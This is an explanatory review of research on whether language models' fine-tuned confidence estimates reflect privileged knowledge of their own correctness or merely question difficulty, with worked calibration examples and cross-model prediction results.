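# Does a language model's fine-tuned confidence report its own knowledge or the difficulty of the question?

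## The question, and why good calibration cannot answer it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Such models answer factual questions fluently whether or not their training gave them the answer, and their false answers are often worded just like their true ones. A natural remedy is to have the model state its confidence in each answer, such as "90%" or "fairly likely". Models tend to do this poorly without special training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

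Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task, works much better. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic problems, and its stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to estimate whether they would answer a trivia question correctly, and those estimates were also well calibrated. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the methods that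 use no fine-tuning.

Good calibration does not show where a confidence number comes from. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 30% to its answer to a question about medieval Georgian tax law. The 30% may come from a trace that a failed attempt at recall left in the model's internal state. Or training may have taught the model that it usually gets questions about obscure legal history wrong, in which case anyone who had seen the same grades could have produced the same number. Kadavath and colleagues raised this second possibility in a footnote, where they wrote that the model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" Confidence based only on difficulty works like a table of error rates by topic, which does not help with the one question within a topic that the model happens to know, or with a topic missing from the table.

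### Collect, grade, train

Almost all studies follow the same basic procedure. Researchers first run the target model, whose correctness they want to predict, on questions with known answers. They then grade its answers. String comparison is enough for multiple choice, but it would reject a free-form answer of "NYC" where the answer key has "New York City", so Kapoor and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, grade the free-form answers. Its estimates of the target's accuracy differed from those of human graders by 8.7 percentage points on average, against 16.8 for string matching, so the labels in this literature contain some noise. Finally, researchers train a predictor model to output the grade from the question, or from the question and the answer together. Kapoor and colleagues used about 20,000 graded answers and trained mostly through LoRA, which adds a small set of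 new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Studies differ in what they use as the grade. Lin and colleagues divided their arithmetic problems into sub-tasks, measured GPT-3's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions from each, and used that accuracy as the label for every question in the sub-task. They point out that a correct "10 × 10 = 100" could receive a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. The training target is therefore a table of difficulty by question type. Kadavath and colleagues instead drew 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". These labels are specific to one question and one model, so a predictor with access to the model's knowledge of that question could lower its training error by using it. But estimating general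 difficulty also lowers the error, and training may well settle on whichever signal is easier to extract.

The trained predictor is also, strictly speaking, a different network from the one that answered. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained adapted copies of ten models to predict the originals' accuracy, and the copies could no longer answer questions. Kapoor and colleagues likewise keep one set of weights for answering and another for estimating confidence. A copy that starts from the original's weights may inherit access to what the original has stored, and its confidence counts as a self-report only if it does.

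### What counts as confidence, and when the model gives it

The word "confidence" covers three kinds of measurement.

Verbalized confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model gives in its output text. The prompt may ask for a percentage or offer a set of labels. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of probabilities.

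Researchers can also read confidence from token probabilities. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) contains prompts that make the contrast plain. Both show the model a question and a candidate answer; one asks for an integer followed by a percent sign, and the other asks only for "Yes" or "No". With the yes/no prompt, researchers take as the confidence the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". This quantity is P(True): the probability a model gives to "yes, this answer is correct" after seeing a question and an answer. (One could also take the probability of the answer's own tokens. Lin and colleagues object that this mixes doubt about the claim with doubt about its phrasing, since a claim with many paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them.)

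Finally, a probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. It produces a probability from these activations without the model writing anything. Kadavath and colleagues used a similar method, an extra output attached to the network, to estimate P(IK) ("probability that I know"), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before it answers. They also tried training the model to state P(IK) as a percentage, but set that approach aside after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

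P(True) and P(IK) differ in timing as well as form, since P(True) is predicted after an answer exists and P(IK) before. Once there is an answer, a predictor can evaluate it as any informed reader would, for example by checking whether James Monroe really was the third president. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that this turns the task into something like reading comprehension, and that prediction before answering is the cleaner setting for studying what a model knows about itself. Yax and colleagues chose to study prediction before answering for much the same reason. That setting is further from ordinary use, where a person mostly wants to know how far to trust an answer they already have.

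| Study | Form of confidence | Moment | Fine-tuning for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Words or numbers in the text; also the probability of the token "True" | After answering | Yes |
| Kadavath and colleagues, P(True) | Token probability | After answering | No |
| Kadavath and colleagues, P(IK) | Extra output on the network | Before answering | Yes |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Probe, or token probability of a yes/no option | After answering | Yes |
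| Yax and colleagues | Probe on an adapted network | Before answering | Yes |

Most rows of the table involve no spoken confidence, and the different forms of confidence often disagree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that, on the same questions where stated confidence was near chance, probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is guessing). *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among repeated samples, and probes across 30 experimental conditions, and concluded that they are not interchangeable measures of one quantity. In the before-and-after figures of Yax and colleagues, the correlation with true accuracy rose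 from 0.04 to 0.73 with training, but the 0.04 comes from stated numbers and the 0.73 from a probe, as they acknowledge. A result about probes is therefore evidence about what information a network contains, and it takes a further step to show that the network's words convey it.

### Three hypotheses about what the training teaches

On the own-knowledge hypothesis, the predictor uses information in the model's state about this particular model and question, such as whether an attempt at recall succeeded. There is some evidence for such a mechanism in models without confidence training. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced the computation in Google's Gemma 3 27B and two other models. Information about confidence collects at the answer's tokens. The network stores it just after the answer and retrieves it later when prompted for a number. This stored information explains much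 more of the stated confidence than token probabilities do. The number therefore probably depends on an evaluation made while answering, but that evaluation might concern either the model's grasp of the fact or only how hard the question looks.

The difficulty hypothesis holds that training teaches a model which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with someone who speaks only English and has a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. This person has a spreadsheet of how often Alice makes mistakes in each language. When Alice speaks, they can recognize the language by its sound, look up her error rate, and give a good estimate of the chance of a mistake without understanding a word. The spreadsheet is specific to Alice, but it records only her average performance in each language and contains no information about the sentence she is now trying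 to say.

Under the firmness hypothesis, which is easier to overlook, the predictor tracks how strongly the model leans towards one answer, right or wrong. For a competent model this is a good proxy for accuracy, since the answers it gives most consistently are mostly correct. The proxy fails where the model has learned a falsehood. If a model puts 97% of its probability on Sydney as the capital of Australia, its answer is very firm but its accuracy is near zero. Yax and colleagues found signs of both signals in their fine-tuned models. Confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, and followed output consistency, a measure of firmness, on questions further away. Kumaran (2026) argues for a related view in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, interpreting the stated confidence of models without confidence training as a readiness to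 stand behind an answer.

These hypotheses are compatible, and a single confidence estimate could draw on all three sources. The model's own knowledge is not always the most useful one. A model that firmly holds a false belief about Australia's capital may have no internal sign of the error, while a predictor that has learned only that questions about capital cities contain traps could rightly lower its estimate.

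### Public and private information

Much of the recent work sorts these possibilities by asking who could have the information. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suppose that the internal state **h** of a model reading a question has two parts:

**h** ≈ **z**(public) ⊕ **z**(private)

The symbol ⊕ means only that the state contains both parts. The public part holds features of the question that any model could extract from the text, such as its subject and the people or places it mentions. The private part holds states specific to this model, such as whether a memory lookup succeeded. Ashuach and colleagues use the term "privileged knowledge" only for private states that predict whether the model's answer is correct. Seo and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between question-side information (domain, format) and model-side information (whether the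 model has the needed knowledge, and how confident it is).

Difficulty is public, while a model's own knowledge is private. Firmness is also private, or mostly so, because how strongly this particular model leans towards Sydney is a fact about that model. So if a predictor with access to a model's own states beats every outside predictor, it is using private information, but that information could be firmness, which would still fail on confident errors.

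What counts as public information also depends on the observer. A classifier that sees only a topic label has much less of it than a large model that reads the whole question. Two models trained on similar text also tend to share gaps in knowledge, so one model's private state can serve as a rough proxy for another's. To address this, Ashuach and colleagues also score their predictors on the disagreement subset, the questions that one of two models answers correctly and the other wrongly. When the predictor runs after the model has answered, the answer is public information too, since anyone can read it.

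### A perfectly calibrated rule that never looks at the model

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |conf_j − acc_j|

Here n_j is the number of answers in bin j. An ECE of 0 is perfect. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks the answers. It is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The two measures are independent. For example, if every confidence were 0.3 or 0.4, doubling them all would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

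Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 500 hard ones with 30%. Its confidence scores come from a rule that has no access to the model and assigns 0.9 to every easy question and 0.3 to every hard one.

| Questions | Confidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 0.9 | 450 | 50 |
| 500 hard | 0.3 | 150 | 350 |

There are two bins, and in each the confidence equals the accuracy:

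ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.3| = 0

For the AUROC, the 600 correct and 400 wrong answers form 240,000 pairs. An easy correct answer outranks a hard wrong one in 450 × 350 = 157,500 of them. The two answers tie when both are easy (450 × 50 = 22,500 pairs) or both hard (150 × 350 = 52,500), which makes 75,000 ties. In the remaining 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs the wrong answer ranks higher. So:

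AUROC = (157,500 + 0.5 × 75,000) / 240,000 = 0.8125

This is a respectable score. Kadavath and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.864 for P(IK) on trivia questions with their 52-billion-parameter model, and a Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.151. The rule's Brier score is 0.15. The match is a coincidence of the numbers in the example and shows nothing about how their model works. But the example does show that a predictor can reach scores like these using only the difficulty of each question.

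ECE doesn't measure how well a predictor separates correct answers from wrong ones. A rule that assigns 0.6 to all thousand questions also has an ECE of 0, because the overall accuracy is 60%, and so does an oracle that assigns 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. AUROC does distinguish them, giving 0.5 to the constant rule and 1 to the oracle, but it doesn't show where a predictor's ability to separate answers comes from. The difficulty rule has an AUROC of 0.5 within the easy questions and within the hard ones, so it scores higher overall only because the set mixes the two. A predictor with weak but real access to the model's state might reach 0.7 on questions of equal difficulty and still look worse than the difficulty rule if one compared only their headline AUROCs.

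Real test sets contain mixtures like this. Seo and colleagues found that the error rates of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on a set of factual questions bunched towards 0 or 1 depending on the subject. Question format has a similar effect, since a pure guess is right half the time on a two-way choice and almost never on an open-ended question.

Lin and colleagues argue from tests on unfamiliar questions that a model's confidence does more than follow a simple rule about difficulty. They trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below some number. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.4 percentage points, against 31.1 for a constant confidence level carried over from training. On multiplication and division, however, the constant level did better, with a gap of 8.5 against 19.0. Lin and colleagues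 also fitted a simple statistical model to obvious signs of difficulty, such as the number of digits and the type of operation. Its squared error was close to the fine-tuned GPT-3's on the questions with several answers (29.7 against 29.0) but higher on multiplication and division (17.7 against 12.7). These results rule out the simplest rules, but a network could learn a far subtler sense of difficulty than three hand-picked features capture, and that sense might also transfer to new questions.

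A demonstration by Kadavath and colleagues does not settle the matter either. Their model gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. A model that tracks its own ability to answer would raise its estimate, but so would a model that judges difficulty, because the article makes the question easy for any reader who notices the answer in it.

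Separating the hypotheses therefore requires tests that vary something other than the questions. Some experiments have one model predict another's correctness, to find out whether a model has any advantage in predicting its own. Question-only predictors use only the text of the question. Probe studies vary which model's internal states the classifier uses. Comparisons with repeated sampling measure confidence against how often the model returns to the same answer. Measures of faithfulness leave out correctness and compare how sure an assertion sounds with how far the model's own repeated answers support it. Behavioural tests give the model a choice, such as whether to answer or abstain, and vary the stakes or the setting to see whether its stated confidence predicts what it does.

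## Experiments in which one model predicts another's correctness

If a model's confidence draws on knowledge that no other model has, the model should predict its own correctness better than another model can. To test this, researchers grade model A's answers to a set of questions, then fine-tune a copy of A and a copy of model B on the same grades. They repeat the procedure with B's answers and test the four resulting predictors on held-out questions. A→A stands for A predicting its own correctness, and B→A for B predicting A's.

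The test depends on training both predictors on the same grades of A's answers, so that both can learn A's error rate in every topic. If A still predicts its own correctness better than B does, the difference must come from something A's weights held before the confidence training began, and access to A's own knowledge is the obvious candidate.

Two other things also move the four scores. Some models are easier to predict than others, for instance because they fail at nearly all mathematics and hardly ever at history. And some predictors are better at the job whatever the target. Both effects drop out if one averages the two self-predictions and subtracts the average of the two cross-predictions:

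self-advantage = ½ (A→A + B→B) − ½ (A→B + B→A)

A predictor that is better overall raises one score in each half of the comparison, so its advantage cancels. The effect of an easy target cancels in the same way. This assumes that the two effects add, which is probably only roughly true. The studies of correctness do not report this figure, but it can be calculated from their published scores.

### Two models with different pretraining

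Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of the test to find out whether P(IK) captured self-knowledge or just the intrinsic difficulty of the questions. They used two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture but different pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. One model went through a high-quality dataset four times, while the other went once through the same dataset mixed with a larger collection of lower-quality web text. They then trained both models, which they call A and B, to estimate P(IK) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, again through an extra output on the network.

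Because the two models got many of the same questions right and wrong, Kadavath and colleagues compared them on the test questions that only one model answered correctly. There were 650 such questions for A and 826 for B. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it got right, but only by about six percentage points. A model with full access to its own knowledge would give high estimates to the questions only it could answer and low ones to the questions only the other could answer, whereas all four averages lie between 0.40 and 0.48.

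The gap is also compatible with the difficulty hypothesis, because each model had trained on grades of its own answers. If A's training data had covered more opera and B's more television, A's grades alone would teach it to give higher estimates to questions about opera, without any access to its own state.

Their other experiment removes this problem by using the full design, with both models trained on the grades of each. The AUROCs were:

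| | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted whether its own answers were correct better than model A did, by 0.026. The two models did equally well at predicting whether A's answers were correct. Kadavath and colleagues called the results "mixed but encouraging", and found similar results when they kept only the questions on which the models differed.

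The self-advantage in this grid is 0.013. The pattern is lopsided, possibly because B was the better predictor in general, which would fit with its knowing more trivia. B's general edge would then have offset A's advantage in predicting itself and doubled B's own. But four numbers without error bars are not enough to confirm this, and an accident of training could also produce a gap of 0.026 for one model and none for the other.

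### An outsider that did better

Kapoor and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion with a different setup, in which the predictor sees the answer as well as the question. In their best-performing method, LoRA + Prompt, the fine-tuned copy reads the question and the proposed answer, followed by a multiple-choice prompt asking whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The confidence is the probability that the copy assigns to "ii", so the method is a trained form of P(True), and the model never writes a percentage.

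Their roughly 20,000 graded answers came from 16 benchmark datasets. They held back 2,000 examples for temperature scaling, which rescales all the confidences by one factor to fit the accuracy better. They also penalized the fine-tuned copy for drifting from the original model's predictions. Averaged over six models, the penalty reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC hardly moved, from 70.2% to 71.6%. A change in training can therefore greatly improve calibration while adding almost nothing to the predictor's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

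The method needs little data. Kapoor and colleagues trained on as few as 200 graded answers. Performance improved with more, but 1,000 were nearly as good as 20,000, and the gain from each extra example shrank after about 5,000. Their training set contained almost nothing from the social sciences, but the estimates were about as good on social-science questions as elsewhere. A model that had only learned a rough error rate for each subject would have had no rate to use for those questions. Learning from so few examples suggests that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use information it already has, though that information might be about the world rather than about itself.

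Kapoor and colleagues tested predictors on other models' answers. The open model Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these uncertainty estimates are probably not specific to the model they describe, and contrasted this with Kadavath and colleagues' suggestion that estimating uncertainty is linked to self-knowledge. They added that one strong open model could supply confidence estimates for many others, including closed models available only through a paid interface.

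The trouble with this result as evidence about self-knowledge is that Mistral 7B is generally the more capable of the two models, and it saw the answers. Suppose LLaMA answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A predictor that knows about Canberra will mark the answer as wrong without any insight into LLaMA. LLaMA, on the other hand, checks its answer against the same false belief that produced it. (Kapoor and colleagues confirmed that their predictors do use the answer, since training them on swapped-in wrong answers made them much worse.)

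Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect of strength in models of different sizes. When one model judged another's answers by P(True), larger models judged better, and smaller models' answers were always easier to judge. LLaMA could therefore have some private knowledge of its own correctness and still predict it less accurately than Mistral does, because knowing the right answer helps more.

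### Qwen and Llama on MMLU

Hiding the answer removes this advantage. The predictor then sees only the question and the target's name, and has to estimate whether the target will answer correctly. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the test both ways on two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3-70B. The two have the same number of layers and the same width, so LoRA should work about equally well on both.

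The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The target models wrote free-text answers averaging about 200 tokens, and a judge model graded them against the answer key. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each predictor on close to 10,000 graded questions and tested it on about 3,500 others. The predictor's confidence is the probability it assigns to the token "yes" when the prompt asks whether the response is correct. In the version without answers, the prompt asks whether the named model will respond correctly.

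| Predictor → target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama → Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen → Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama → Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

When shown the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, by a wide margin in AUROC. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. The effect is even clearer within Google's Gemma 3 family. When shown its own answers, Gemma3-4B predicted whether they were correct with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma3-27B did so with 83.1% accuracy when shown the same answers.

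When the answer was hidden, the gap between Llama and Qwen in predicting Llama's correctness closed. Llama's accuracy was 77.6%, and Qwen's was 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues highlight these figures as a sign that models have little privileged information about their own correctness.

The accuracies are weaker evidence than they look. Llama gets about 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting "correct" would score about 78%, and neither predictor does better. For Qwen, the predictors score 83.1% and 82.8%, just under the 83.5% that Qwen gets right. Both predictors could have learned a lot about which questions a model is likely to miss without gaining accuracy, because there are few questions that the model is more likely to get wrong than right. This also weakens the observation by Xiao and colleagues that accuracy depends most clearly on which model's record the predictor trained on, since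 accuracy on Qwen's answers is higher largely because Qwen is right more often.

AUROC does not reward the constant rule, and it gives a slightly different picture. Qwen predicted Llama a little better than Llama did, by 0.006. But Qwen's lead in predicting itself was 0.031. That is what one would expect if Qwen were a somewhat better predictor in general and each model also had a small advantage at home. The self-advantage comes out at 0.013, the same as for the models A and B of Kadavath and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues also publish AUROCs for several pairs of smaller models, which allow the same calculation:

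| Pair of models | Study | Answer shown | Self-advantage in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, 12 billion parameters | Kadavath and colleagues | No | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Xiao and colleagues | No | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Xiao and colleagues | No | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Xiao and colleagues | No | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Xiao and colleagues | Yes | −0.017 |
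| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Xiao and colleagues | Yes | −0.014 |

All four grids without answers slightly favor self-prediction, but the noise is about as large as the advantage. Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own correctness without answers, 0.719 in one table and 0.730 in another, presumably from separate training runs. They conclude that self-prediction has no consistent advantage. An equally fair conclusion is that any advantage is around 0.01 and that nobody has yet run the test often enough to distinguish that from zero.

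When the answers are shown, another model becomes better than the model that wrote them at predicting whether they are correct. This may be because a model is especially bad at judging its own mistakes. The false belief that led it to a wrong answer is still there when it checks, while another model has different false beliefs and catches some of the errors.

Hiding the answer doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because a stronger model may still be better at seeing that a question is hard or at spotting the trap in it, although Xiao and colleagues argue that greater knowledge cannot help a predictor that has no answer to grade. Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of the older Qwen2.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.751, while Qwen2.5-7B predicted its own with an AUROC of 0.719. This is a reason to prefer the balanced calculation to any single comparison between a model and an outside predictor.

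Fine-tuning itself might hide self-knowledge, for instance by steering the network towards signs of difficulty that other models can also detect. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters without any confidence training. Each model predicted its own correctness and that of the other four. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every model, with AUROCs between 0.794 and 0.844, and its lowest score was on itself. Mistral-7B was close to guessing on the other four models (0.506 to 0.553) and did better on itself (0.633), but all the other models predicted Mistral's correctness better than Mistral did. Self-predictions averaged 0.685 and cross-predictions 0.694.

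Even trained predictors reached only about 0.75 when they saw the question alone. These scores are higher, so the models presumably saw the answers too. If so, the grid shows again that strong models are good graders. Kapoor and colleagues found that prompting a model for its confidence without fine-tuning it is a crude way to measure what it knows, so a failure here is weaker evidence than a failure after fine-tuning.

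### One predictor for eight models

If a copy of a model predicts that model's correctness no better than a different model does, there is no reason to train a separate predictor for every model. Xiao and colleagues trained a single network, Qwen3-8B, on the graded MMLU answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including its own answers. The prompt contained the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it. They compared this generalized predictor with eight specific ones, each trained on the graded answers of a single model.

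The generalized predictor beat the specific ones on all eight targets. Its average AUROC was 0.866 against 0.825, and its average accuracy was 82.9% against 80.7%, with a similar ECE of 2 to 3%. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had not trained on, it had an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on that model's answers. On Spider, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries, a version trained on six models again beat the specific predictors.

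This comparison has little bearing on self-knowledge, because the specific predictors also started from Qwen3-8B. For seven of the eight targets, both predictors are therefore judging a different model. The exception is Qwen3-8B's prediction of its own correctness. Adding the records of the seven other models to its own raised its AUROC from 0.835 to 0.867.

The amount of training data explains part of the gap. Xiao and colleagues trained the generalized predictor on as many examples as all the specific predictors combined, about eight times as many as any one of them. When they trained both kinds until overfitting began, the gap narrowed but remained (0.912 against 0.894 for Llama3.1-8B). A shortage of training time therefore can't explain the remaining gap, but a shortage of examples still could.

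The extra records can help only because much of what predicts one model's errors also predicts another's. When the predictor sees the response, the most transferable skill is checking whether the answer is right. In a variant that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the target model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC by just 0.005, so the predictor relied little on any particular model's profile.

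The generalized predictor's calibration transferred less well than its ranking. When it was trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, against 0.895 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, but its ECE was 10.5% against 2.3%. Fitting a correction on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 3.1%. The network could tell good answers from bad ones on the new questions but lacked the overall error rate on them, which is the kind of information a table of past performance contains.

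### Self-prediction of other kinds

The same design has given clearer support for self-knowledge when models predict behaviour instead of correctness. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a response would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same record of that behaviour did, even when the other model was generally stronger. When the researchers later changed a model's behaviour, its predictions of itself changed too. The advantage held for simple behaviours, but the models struggled when a prediction required reasoning over a long output, such as a story.

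Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adapted this logic to explanations. They gave models such tasks as predicting from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an explanation along with the answer. Another model then had to guess how the first would answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation in front of it and once without. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

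gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesser is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 30%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%, or 1.7 points before rounding) and largest for OpenAI's GPT-5 family (35.9% against 31.7%, or 4.3 points before rounding), and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Part of the advantage could come from the reasoning that some models write out before answering, which the substitute model was not given, but that cannot explain the result for Gemma 3, whose models do not write such reasoning. The substitute explanations still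 provided around nine tenths of the benefit, so most of an explanation's usefulness came from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage. They had an automated investigator look for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case Gemma-3-27B claimed that the call randomNum(10, 2) in a short program returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". From such experiments they built a training set in which a model sees its own transcript and has to judge, yes or no, whether a given edit would have changed its behaviour.

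Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on cases about themselves and on cases about each other. For each target model, the other model did as well as the target itself. Training made the models much better at the task, but they were still about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target and only read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed for a narrower version of the task, in which the edit removes a hint that researchers had planted in the prompt.

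These results are less contradictory than they seem, because the tasks require different information. A model asked whether its response would favour the long-term option can, in principle, compute the beginning of that response and use it to answer. Karvonen and colleagues ask how the model would have responded to a prompt it has not received, and its state at that moment need not contain the answer.

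Unlike a model's behaviour or how firmly it holds an answer, whether the answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model. Evidence that models can predict their own behaviour therefore better supports the claim that they have access to how firmly they hold an answer than the claim that they have access to whether it is right.

### What a null result can show

If another model predicts a model's correctness as well as the model itself does, a good self-prediction score is not evidence of self-knowledge. A model could reach an AUROC of 0.75 on MMLU or 0.86 on TriviaQA without privileged access if a predictor that lacks such access scores about the same. In these experiments, this kind of training gave models of 7 to 72 billion parameters an advantage of about 0.01 in AUROC over other models at predicting their own correctness on general-knowledge questions with the answer hidden.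 Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer can therefore ask the strongest judge available, whichever model wrote the answer.

These results show only what the training drew out of the model, which may hold more information about its own knowledge. If a question's subject and wording already predict most of the grades, one pass through 10,000 examples may not be enough to pick up a weak sign of failed recall. Both studies with hidden answers also used question sets on which the models mostly agree, which can hide a model's advantage in predicting its own correctness when only the overall score is considered. But when Kadavath and colleagues checked the questions that split their two models, the result changed little.

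Lucky guesses on MMLU further limit how much self-knowledge can help a model predict its own correctness. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question still gets it right a quarter of the time, and no predictor, including the model itself, can tell which guesses will be right. This lowers every predictor's score.

The comparisons also provide no evidence about verbalized confidence, because in all the trained ones the confidence score came from an extra output or from the probability of a yes/no token.

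Perhaps the most important limit of these experiments is that the outside predictor is also a language model and shares many of the target's gaps in knowledge. It can therefore use its own failure to recall an answer to predict that the target will fail too. The models that Kadavath and colleagues compared even had one pretraining dataset in common. If the outside model predicts the target's correctness as well as the target does, this does not show that both are judging difficulty from the text, so a tie cannot separate self-knowledge from difficulty. Measuring how much the wording of a question reveals requires a predictor too simple to know any of the answers.

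## Predictors that see only the question

Seo and colleagues built such a predictor from sBERT, a small network that converts a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its general meaning. Their version has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than their target model, LLaMA-3-8B. sBERT can detect that a question concerns chemistry or asks for a date, but it is too small to store many facts. Seo and colleagues graded LLaMA's answers to several sets of factual questions, then trained a classifier to predict the grades from sBERT's embeddings of the questions. The classifier has no access to LLaMA's internal state and learns about LLaMA only from the grades. They call the classifier's score the approximate question-side effect.

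Across six datasets, the question-only classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.667 on Mintaka, a set of crowd-written questions, to 0.826 on ParaRel, which asks for simple facts in fixed templates. The other four (HaluEval, SimpleQuestions, HotpotQA and Explain, which asks for a free-form explanation of a person, place or work) fell between 0.68 and 0.70. Earlier papers had reported AUROCs above 0.80 on such data for predictors that read a model's hidden state. If a classifier that sees only the question reaches 0.70, much of those scores may come from the questions.

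The same classifier looks less impressive when judged by accuracy. Seo and colleagues point out that, on every dataset, its accuracy exceeded the share of questions LLaMA got right. But LLaMA got most questions wrong on four of the six datasets, so the fair baseline there is a rule that always predicts an error. On SimpleQuestions, that rule would be right about 80% of the time, and the classifier was right 82.4% of the time. On Explain, the rule would score 68.4%, and the classifier scored 65.7%. The classifier ranks questions by difficulty fairly well, but often not sharply enough to change a yes/no prediction.

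### Three shortcuts, and what happens without them

Seo and colleagues traced the classifier's success to three main features of the datasets, one of which is incomplete answer keys. For example, ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a predictor trained on such marks learns that answers to questions about people's fields of work tend to be marked wrong. This pattern comes from the answer key and would disappear if someone fixed the key. Mintaka avoids the problem by adding details to each question until only one answer fits.

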